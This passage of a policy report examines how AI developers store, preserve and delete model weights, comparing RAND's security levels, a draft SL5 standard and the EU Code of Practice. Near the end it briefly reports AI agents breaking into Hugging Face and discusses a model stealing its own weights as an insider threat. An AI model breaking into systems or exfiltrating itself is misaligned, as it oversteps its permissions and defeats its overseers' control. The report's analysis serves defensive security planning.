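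Other developers have been vaguer. On 1 May 2025, Altman posted that OpenAI would keep GPT-4's weights "on a special hard drive" for future historians, as TechRadar's *Goodbye, ChatGPT-4* reports. The post describes cold storage, but it covers only one model and sets no minimum period. In *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a programmer asks whether the company puts GPT-4o's weights in cold storage or deletes them. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that Anthropic's steps go beyond anything he has seen at other developers.

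### Can a developer both preserve and minimise?

A promise to keep a model forever conflicts with minimisation, because any copy can be stolen. If an offline copy has a 0.1% chance of being stolen each year, the chance over 30 years is about 3%. But a theft would do the most harm in the first year or so, when the developer would be keeping the model anyway. After that, preservation adds a small chance of theft each year, but few thieves want an old model.

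Anthropic's promise is also limited to the weights of finished models, so the company can delete optimiser state, training checkpoints, quantised versions and spare research copies without breaking it. Two or three encrypted offline copies would satisfy the promise, and a careful developer would keep those as a backup anyway. For nearly all retired models, the conflict is therefore smaller than either side tends to assume.

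Some conflict remains between preserving models and protecting data. A preserved model needs a working key for decades, and a thief could look for any spare key the developer keeps. If a model can recite someone's private details, the developer can't both preserve it whole and make it forget them. Models that only staff used are the hardest case. They may be well ahead of any free model when the developer retires them, so they belong in cold storage from the first day.

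The promise also lasts only as long as the company. A bankrupt developer might sell or wipe its disks. An outside custodian would be better placed to keep the model, but that means trusting one more organisation with it.

Preserving a model is worth little if nobody can run it. Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* discuss whether a developer should restart old models from time to time. One expects this to cost nearly as much as running them permanently. Another replies that the computing cost would be negligible but the cost of reinstalling old software might not be. The second commenter seems right about computing, since running a model on 25 chips for one day a month would cost $14,400 a year, about a thirtieth of what it would cost to run it all year. Restarting it once a year would be enough to show that the file, the key and the software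 still work together.

### What waiting does to research

The example's $5,500 per retrieval is a worst case, because researchers who have notice of the delay can usually do other work for a day. Five retrievals a year would cost at most $27,500. Two hundred could cost as much as $1.1 million, and a developer with that many requests has probably put files in the vault that people still need.

Some of the harm from slow access goes unrecorded. A researcher with a hunch that would take an hour to check may not bother to file a request, find three approvers and wait two days, so nobody learns what the check would have shown. This is probably the strongest objection to delay, especially for safety research, where the old or unusual versions of a model are often the interesting ones.

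Researchers who do get a file have a reason to hold on to it. If each retrieval takes two days, copying the checkpoint to a private folder saves two days next time. If there are five retrievals a year, one researcher in ten keeps a private copy, and each such copy has a 20% chance of being stolen within the year, the chance of a theft is

1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.2)⁵ ≈ 9.6%.

These figures are invented, but they show how easily a strict vault could leave the model less safe than a relaxed one. Other fields face this risk too. *Twelve quick tips for designing AI-driven HPC workflows* (2026) warns scientists who use shared computers not to copy raw data to uncontrolled scratch space, the disks those computers provide for temporary files. It suggests putting temporary data in encrypted scratch space or in memory, and clearing it when the job ends.

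A rule against private copies won't achieve much if official access is too frustrating, so it works better to make that access good enough that people use it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) recommends that Google DeepMind limit the number of people who can access weights on their own. To make that possible, it proposes interfaces that let staff do their normal work on a model and that security staff can then harden. These interfaces have to keep up with the research, because somebody will look for a copy of the weights as soon as they need to run an experiment that the interfaces don't support.

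Smaller measures also help. Researchers can book a checkpoint in advance and write their code during the two-day wait. Approvers can authorise a series of files for one study in a single decision. The team can test its software on a small public model first, so that the checkpoint copy does not expire before the team has fixed the code.

### Emergencies

If the right files are in hot storage, developers need the vault urgently only when every hot copy is lost or suspect at once, for instance after sabotage. If the service from the earlier example were completely down, a 48-hour wait would cost up to $10 million in revenue. If that happens once in 50 years, the average cost is $200,000 a year, which is not trivial but may be acceptable for a copy that an intruder can't obtain quickly. The true cost is likely to be lower, because engineers would need some of the two days anyway to remove the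 intruder and rebuild the servers before they could safely load the model.

### What to delete, store offline or keep at hand

The table applies these needs to the trillion-weight model and the other data that its developer holds.

| Asset | Where it belongs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Three newest full checkpoints | Hot | A crashed run restarts from them |
| Daily full checkpoints | Hot for a week, then delete | Hidden hardware faults can take days to find |
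| All other full checkpoints | Delete | Newer ones replace them |
| Weekly or daily snapshots of the weights | Cold | Research on training, which can wait |
| Checkpoint from before safety training | Cold between training rounds | The next round starts from it, and it has no refusals to remove |
| Candidates for further training | Hot until the choice, then delete | Nobody needs the rejected ones |
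| Research and evaluation copies | Hot for the project, then delete | The developer can copy the master again |
| Current release | Hot | Customers are using it |
| Previous release | Hot for about a month, then cold | A rollback can't wait a day |
| Rejected quantised copies | Delete | Engineers can remake them from the master |
| Master file and its backups | Cold, in three places | Retraining would cost $90 million |
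| Retired models | Cold, unless still in service | Preservation, investigations and occasional research |
| Bulk training data | Hot during training, then cold | The next model, an audit or a lawsuit may need it |
| User conversations | Hot while the user keeps them, then delete | Old chats help thieves more than the developer |
| Logs under a court order | Cold | The developer must keep them but seldom reads them |
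| Stored logits and spare outputs | Delete | The model can produce them again |
| Research records | Hot during the project, then one cold copy | Staff may need to check old results and failed experiments |
| Keys | Hot in an HSM for production, split and offline for the vault | Servers restart at all hours, but people seldom open the vault |

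## What standards and laws require and what developers report

Sorting copies as in the table above is largely voluntary for developers. The most detailed published advice on storing weights comes from researchers, who can't enforce it. The European Union has a law on advanced models and a voluntary code that sets out one way to comply with it. Developers also publish their own promises, which they can change.

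### RAND's benchmarks for storage

For each of its five security levels, RAND lists the measures it considers the minimum for stopping the matching category of attacker. Each level includes everything in the levels below it. These are the measures that most affect stored copies:

| Level | Where the weights may be | Encryption and keys | Who may copy or handle them |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Mainly in a standard cloud company's data centres | At least 128-bit, in storage and over untrusted networks | Relevant staff, with a log of each access |
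| SL2 | Only on servers, never on laptops | At least 256-bit, with all keys in a key management system | Relevant staff, if every copy meets the SL2 rules |
| SL3 | A few centrally managed locations, on machines with no less secure use | As SL2 | At most 20 people can copy, and several people approve each copy |
| SL4 | Physically separate setups with hardware limits on output | Adds confidential computing, when available | As SL3, with no access for outside companies |
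| SL5 | A completely isolated network, or sealed devices that can't output the weights | No way to recover a lost key | As SL4, and nobody works alone |

SL1 requires little beyond what a modern cloud account already provides. SL2 is stricter, but its detailed benchmark lets researchers copy the weights to other servers without registering them, even though RAND's short summary of SL2 calls for keeping all copies on a limited number of monitored systems. Each copy must still meet the SL2 rules, and the developer must either block copies that don't or search for them regularly. A developer can therefore reach SL2 without the inventory described earlier. SL2 also leaves out insiders, although RAND counts them among the biggest risks at that level and unregistered copies are an obvious target for them.

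At SL3, researchers can no longer make their own copies of the weights. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits output, and up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network. Their permissions lapse unless somebody renews them.

SL3 also appears to rule out the ordinary cloud archive tiers. RAND wants the weights on a cloud network reserved for sensitive data, on machines not shared with other organisations. It makes no exception for files that the developer encrypts before uploading, even though the cloud company never has the key. Encryption alone isn't enough because SL3 also requires two independent layers of security, each of which should hold if the other fails completely. If intruders can easily copy the encrypted file from a shared machine, only the encryption is left. RAND raises the number of layers to four at SL4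 and eight at SL5.

At SL4, the weights stay in what RAND calls a protected setup, which can be a single machine or a whole data centre. Hardware limits how much data can leave it over a network, even to the developer's own offices. RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't meet these rules, because the developer's machines need at least a room to themselves. Staff also strip out Wi-Fi parts, remove USB ports or fill them with epoxy, and keep phones and memory sticks away from the machines. These measures make it harder to steal the weights on a disk, but they also get in the way of legitimate backups, so the developer has to leave one closely guarded way to write them.

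SL5 creates a bigger problem for backups. RAND expects training and much of the research to happen on the isolated network, and production to use the proposed sealed devices described in the section on encryption. The only exception to its 1% limit on disks leaving that network is for one of these devices. Read literally, the limit would stop a developer from carrying an encrypted copy of the trillion-weight model to a second building, unless the isolated network already extended there. All three backups might then be in one place, where a single fire could destroy them.

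RAND may not have had backups in mind when it wrote its benchmarks. It considered five settings, none of which is archival storage: training, research, internal use, public access through an interface, and use on a customer's premises. Rules that apply to every copy also cover archived ones, but the benchmarks don't set an expiry date for spare copies, a deadline for deleting them or a fixed waiting period for retrieving them.

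RAND offers the benchmarks as information for security teams, not as a standard that a developer can pass or fail, and doesn't specify which level a given model needs. The upper levels borrow from American government requirements, including those for top-secret intelligence, but RAND doesn't ask developers to obtain government accreditation. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. Their opinions on the top levels ranged from believing that the SL3 measures would stop every attacker to believing that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A developer that claims to meet SL4 or SL5 is therefore relying on a list of measures that the experts disputed.

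### The draft SL5 Standard

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft standard as an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls. They keep NIST's text for each control they select and add instructions for AI developers. Version 0.1, from March 2026, covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and new chips. It is meant to let a developer switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

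The draft uses the layout described in the section on archives, an offline network that holds the weights on separate groups of machines, each within a single building. It calls these groups Weight Enclaves. Only tested and signed code may run in an enclave, and nobody may write and run programs there interactively. A researcher who wants to examine the weights in a new way therefore has to submit a program and wait for approval, even if the weights are in hot storage.

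The buildings follow ICD 705, the US government's rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. The rooms normally have no windows, and wireless devices are forbidden. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if protected material is left out, or within 15 minutes if it is locked in approved containers whenever the room is empty. Staff can lock a backup disk in a safe but not a running server, so a cold copy may be somewhat easier to guard.

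In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues disagree with RAND about moving weights on disks. RAND's SL5 rules out carrying the full weights on an ordinary disk, while the draft requires encrypted physical media for any transfer too large for an enclave's output limit. The draft's approach is more practical because it lets a developer keep backups in several buildings using existing equipment, but it also means that a courier sometimes carries a complete copy of the model.

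The same rule makes it difficult to train one model in several buildings. After each training step, the machines normally share gradients, the corrections they have calculated for every weight. For the trillion-weight model, one uncompressed set of gradients takes up 2 TB at 16 bits each. Sending one set would take about four years at the output limit of 16 kilobytes a second used as an example earlier. A courier could carry 2 TB across a city in an hour, but even that is far too slow, because Meta's cluster of 100,000 GPUs, described in the previous section, takes only about 20 seconds per step.

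Thiergart and colleagues treat this as an open question. One speculative idea is to train with rewards in several enclaves and exchange gradients on disks once a day. Each enclave would work alone between exchanges, and it is uncertain how well a model would learn that way. Another is to connect the enclaves with encrypted links. The draft already requires links between facilities on the wider network to pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers. It does not settle whether even that would protect a long-distance connection from the most capable states, and it asks for evidence.

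The draft also leaves out serving customers, one of RAND's hardest problems. The network it describes contains nothing that the public can reach, so it covers only training, research and internal use. The draft is written for a developer whose models do most of its research, on the expectation that such models will be worth more for that work than for sale. A developer that sells access to the same model would still need another way to protect the production copies.

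For cold storage, the draft's main weakness is that it has no chapters on media protection or contingency planning, which in NIST's catalogue cover handling and wiping storage media and making backups. NIST's own controls would still apply, since Thiergart and colleagues expect developers to also adopt most of the existing high-security requirements. But those controls weren't written to protect a 2 TB file from theft by a rival state.

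Developers also have a lot of discretion. They decide which models need SL5 protection, and a company's own security chief can certify its buildings. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether this self-certification provides meaningful assurance, whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, and what its output limit should be.

### The EU's Code of Practice

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are among the laws that several governments have passed on the most advanced AI models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which accompanies the European Union's AI Act, gives detailed guidance on stored weights. It is part of a code of practice published in July 2025, and independent experts led the drafting.

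The Code is voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can also show that they comply with the Act by other suitable means. A company that doesn't sign therefore has no duty to keep the Code's records, but it must still obey the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter the clearest account to date of how the EU expects leading developers to test and secure their models.

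The chapter applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each token of text. If the trillion-weight model learned from 20 trillion tokens and used all its weights for each one, the total would be

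6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations,

which is twelve times the threshold. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years and asked the Commission to update it.

Companies that sign promise to protect any weights that they haven't published. The listed measures are:

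- a secure internal registry of every device and location where weights are stored
- access controls on those devices, with alerts if someone copies weights to an unmanaged device
- encryption in storage and transport, at 256-bit strength or more, with the keys on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip inside a computer
- decryption only for legitimate use, and only into memory that doesn't keep its contents
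- confidential computing, as appropriate
- limited access to data centres, with regular inspections for intruders and unauthorised devices.

The registry requirement is stricter than RAND's SL2, which allows unregistered copies. The requirement also covers archived copies, although the measures don't mention archives. The decryption rule forbids software from leaving an unencrypted copy of the weights in a cache folder or on a server's local disk, a problem described in the section on minimisation.

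The TPM rule suits running servers better than offline storage. A developer that splits a key among five people and stores the shares offline probably departs from the rule's wording. But signatories may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective if they justify the change in a report to the European AI Office. A split key should be easy to justify, since no single machine or person can then release the weights.

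The Code does much less to reduce the number of copies. A developer with forty encrypted copies on managed devices could comply if all forty were in the registry. Signatories agree to limit how many people have direct access to the weights, but the Code, unlike RAND, doesn't give a number. Signatories also have to check at least every six months who and what has permission to access the weights. The measures don't include an expiry date for copies, approval by several people or a retrieval delay.

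Each signatory also chooses which attackers it means to stop and names them in a security goal, taking into account its models' current and expected capabilities. It must then explain in its report how its measures meet the goal and how far they match guidance such as RAND's. Two companies could both follow the Code while aiming to stop different attackers, such as criminals or states.

A signatory must protect a model until it publishes the weights or securely deletes them. A model is also exempt if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. If the earlier estimates of how quickly downloadable models catch up are right, this exemption might apply to many models within about a year of release.

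The exemption is less clear for a model that is weaker than the free models overall but better at one dangerous task, such as hacking, because the text doesn't explain how to compare them. A cautious developer would keep protecting such a model until free models matched it in every dangerous ability. The developer would also have to protect a model that can recite private information, because data-protection law applies however weak the model has become.

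The table compares the three documents. RAND's benchmarks and the SL5 draft are recommendations, and the Code is a voluntary commitment backed by a law.

| | RAND's benchmarks | Thiergart and colleagues' draft | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to follow it | Nobody | Nobody | Companies that sign |
| Which models it covers | Those with weights critical to secure | Those the developer designates | Systemic-risk models, unless a free model is better |
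| Control of copies | Searches or blocking at SL2, a few central stores from SL3 | Weights stay in enclaves | Registry of every device and location |
| Full model on an encrypted disk | Possible with approval at SL3, ruled out at SL5 except in a sealed device | Required for large transfers | Possible, if registered |
| Copies that serve the public | Covered, but SL5 needs new hardware | Not covered | Covered |

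### What developers report

In August 2026, OpenAI tightened security for a model that already existed. Its Preparedness Framework, a company policy, links dangerous abilities to required safeguards. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High, the level below.

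Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. OpenAI paused internal activities that did not yet meet its "strengthened security control requirements" (quoted by IT Brief New Zealand). This phrase does not specify whether the requirements cover spare checkpoints and backups or only the systems that run the model.

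Pausing work on a model doesn't delete its files. By 7 August, Astra's weights were already in whatever checkpoints, research copies and backups OpenAI had made under its earlier rules. A developer can apply stricter rules to old copies only if it knows where they are, so it needs an inventory of them before the test results arrive.

It also needs to have built most of its defences by then. OpenAI confirmed on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that Astra met the Critical threshold. With suitable tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it two days later, 27 days after the first announcement. The SL5 Task Force's target for switching to SL5 is six months, almost seven times as long, and RAND warns that some top-level measures may take years.

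OpenAI's public explanations have concentrated on dangers other than theft. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company said it was strengthening monitoring, alignment and containment throughout training because of the evidence about Astra and an incident in July in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face. At the release, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described stronger protections against harmful cyber actions by the model.

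Containment and storage security overlap, because a model that can break into well-protected systems might also break into the one that stores its weights. The EU Code counts a model stealing itself as an insider threat, and the Code's signatories agree to isolate running models from other systems. Thiergart and colleagues also treat a misbehaving model as an insider, but leave measures specific to that threat for a later version.

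Anthropic has been more specific about access to weights, with its two-person rule and preliminary limits on outgoing data. But its promise to preserve retired models doesn't specify how many copies to keep, whether they are offline or how long retrieval takes. The Google DeepMind proposal described in the previous section was a recommendation by researchers, so it isn't evidence of what the company does.

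Developers' staff also help write standards that their employers haven't adopted. OpenAI's head of information security and Anthropic's deputy head of information security both contributed to the SL5 draft. The draft states that contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it, and it doesn't bind either company.

### Outside checks

These accounts of company practice come from the developers themselves, and publishing the details outsiders would need to check them could help a thief. The closest thing to an outside assessment is the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, which states that current best practice at leading developers falls short of SL5. The task force also thinks that, on the present course, developers will probably automate AI research before they reach that level. It is well placed to judge because it works closely with these companies' security staff, but its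 statement is about the industry in general and doesn't report an inspection of any one company.

EU officials get more information than the public does. Signatories to the Code send the AI Office a report on each model by the time they put it on the market. With a few exceptions, they update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. Each report must describe the company's security measures and include any available findings from outside security reviews, but signatories need such reviews only if their own expertise is inadequate. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules by requesting information, demanding access to a model or ordering a recall. Its ability to check many claims about storage depends partly on its staff. The experts who led the drafting of the Code urged it to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people.

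RAND recommends much more demanding tests. At SL2, an accredited outside company tries to break in before the developer considers the system secure. At SL3, an elite team gets employee passwords and the system's code so it can act as a dishonest insider. At SL4, the developer places software next to the weights that tries to copy itself to the internet, and a team starts from the server and looks for ways to get data out.

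Tests like these can reveal a way to steal the weights, but they don't show whether a developer deleted an old checkpoint when it said it had. An auditor can't prove that a company has no forgotten copies, but could measure how well the company searches for them by hiding dummy weight files on its machines and asking the security team to find them. If the team found all 20 of 20, the auditor could be 95% confident that the search would miss fewer than about 14% of similar files (1 − 0.05^(1/20)). The dummies would have to include rounded-off, compressed and renamed versions of the master as well as exact duplicates.
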